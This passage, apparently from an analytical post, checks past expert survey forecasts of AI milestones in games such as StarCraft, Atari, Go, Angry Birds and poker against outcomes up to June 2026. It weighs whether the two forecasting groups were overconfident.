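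Alexander counted six of the survey's 32 milestones as forecast too early and six as forecast too late, and saw no consistent bias. His table seems to contain eight that were forecast too early, including StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari item, although AI reached three of the eight within a year of the forecast date. None of the six forecasts that were too late was about playing a game, though one was about explaining a program's moves, which is largely a language task.

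Levermore also found that AI had progressed more slowly than forecast in games and robotics, and faster in text and coding. We would expect this if progress depends on effort, because the leading labs turned from games to language models during those years. But neither he nor Alexander counted Agent57 as a success, which makes the researchers look more optimistic about games than they were.

The ten-year forecasts allow a rough check. For all seven game-playing items, including poker and StarCraft, the fixed-probability group's answers imply about five successes by June 2026, and the fixed-years group's imply three or four. The public record shows two, if six-player poker and Agent57 both count. If the seven outcomes were independent, the chance of two or fewer successes would be less than 1% under the fixed-probability group's forecasts and about 17% under the fixed-years group's.

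But the outcomes were probably no more independent than those for poker and StarCraft alone, so the low total is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 1% suggests.

Four of the items have disputed or unclear outcomes (poker, StarCraft, all Atari games and the random game). The 50% dates for the other three, Angry Birds, 20-minute Atari and Go, have all passed without a known success, so these forecasts lean towards being too early. But Angry Birds is the only one where both groups were confident and people are known to have tried for years. The fixed-years group, which was half of the sample, gave the Atari item only a 40% chance by June 2026 and the Go item only 10%, so it would not be surprised that neither has happened.
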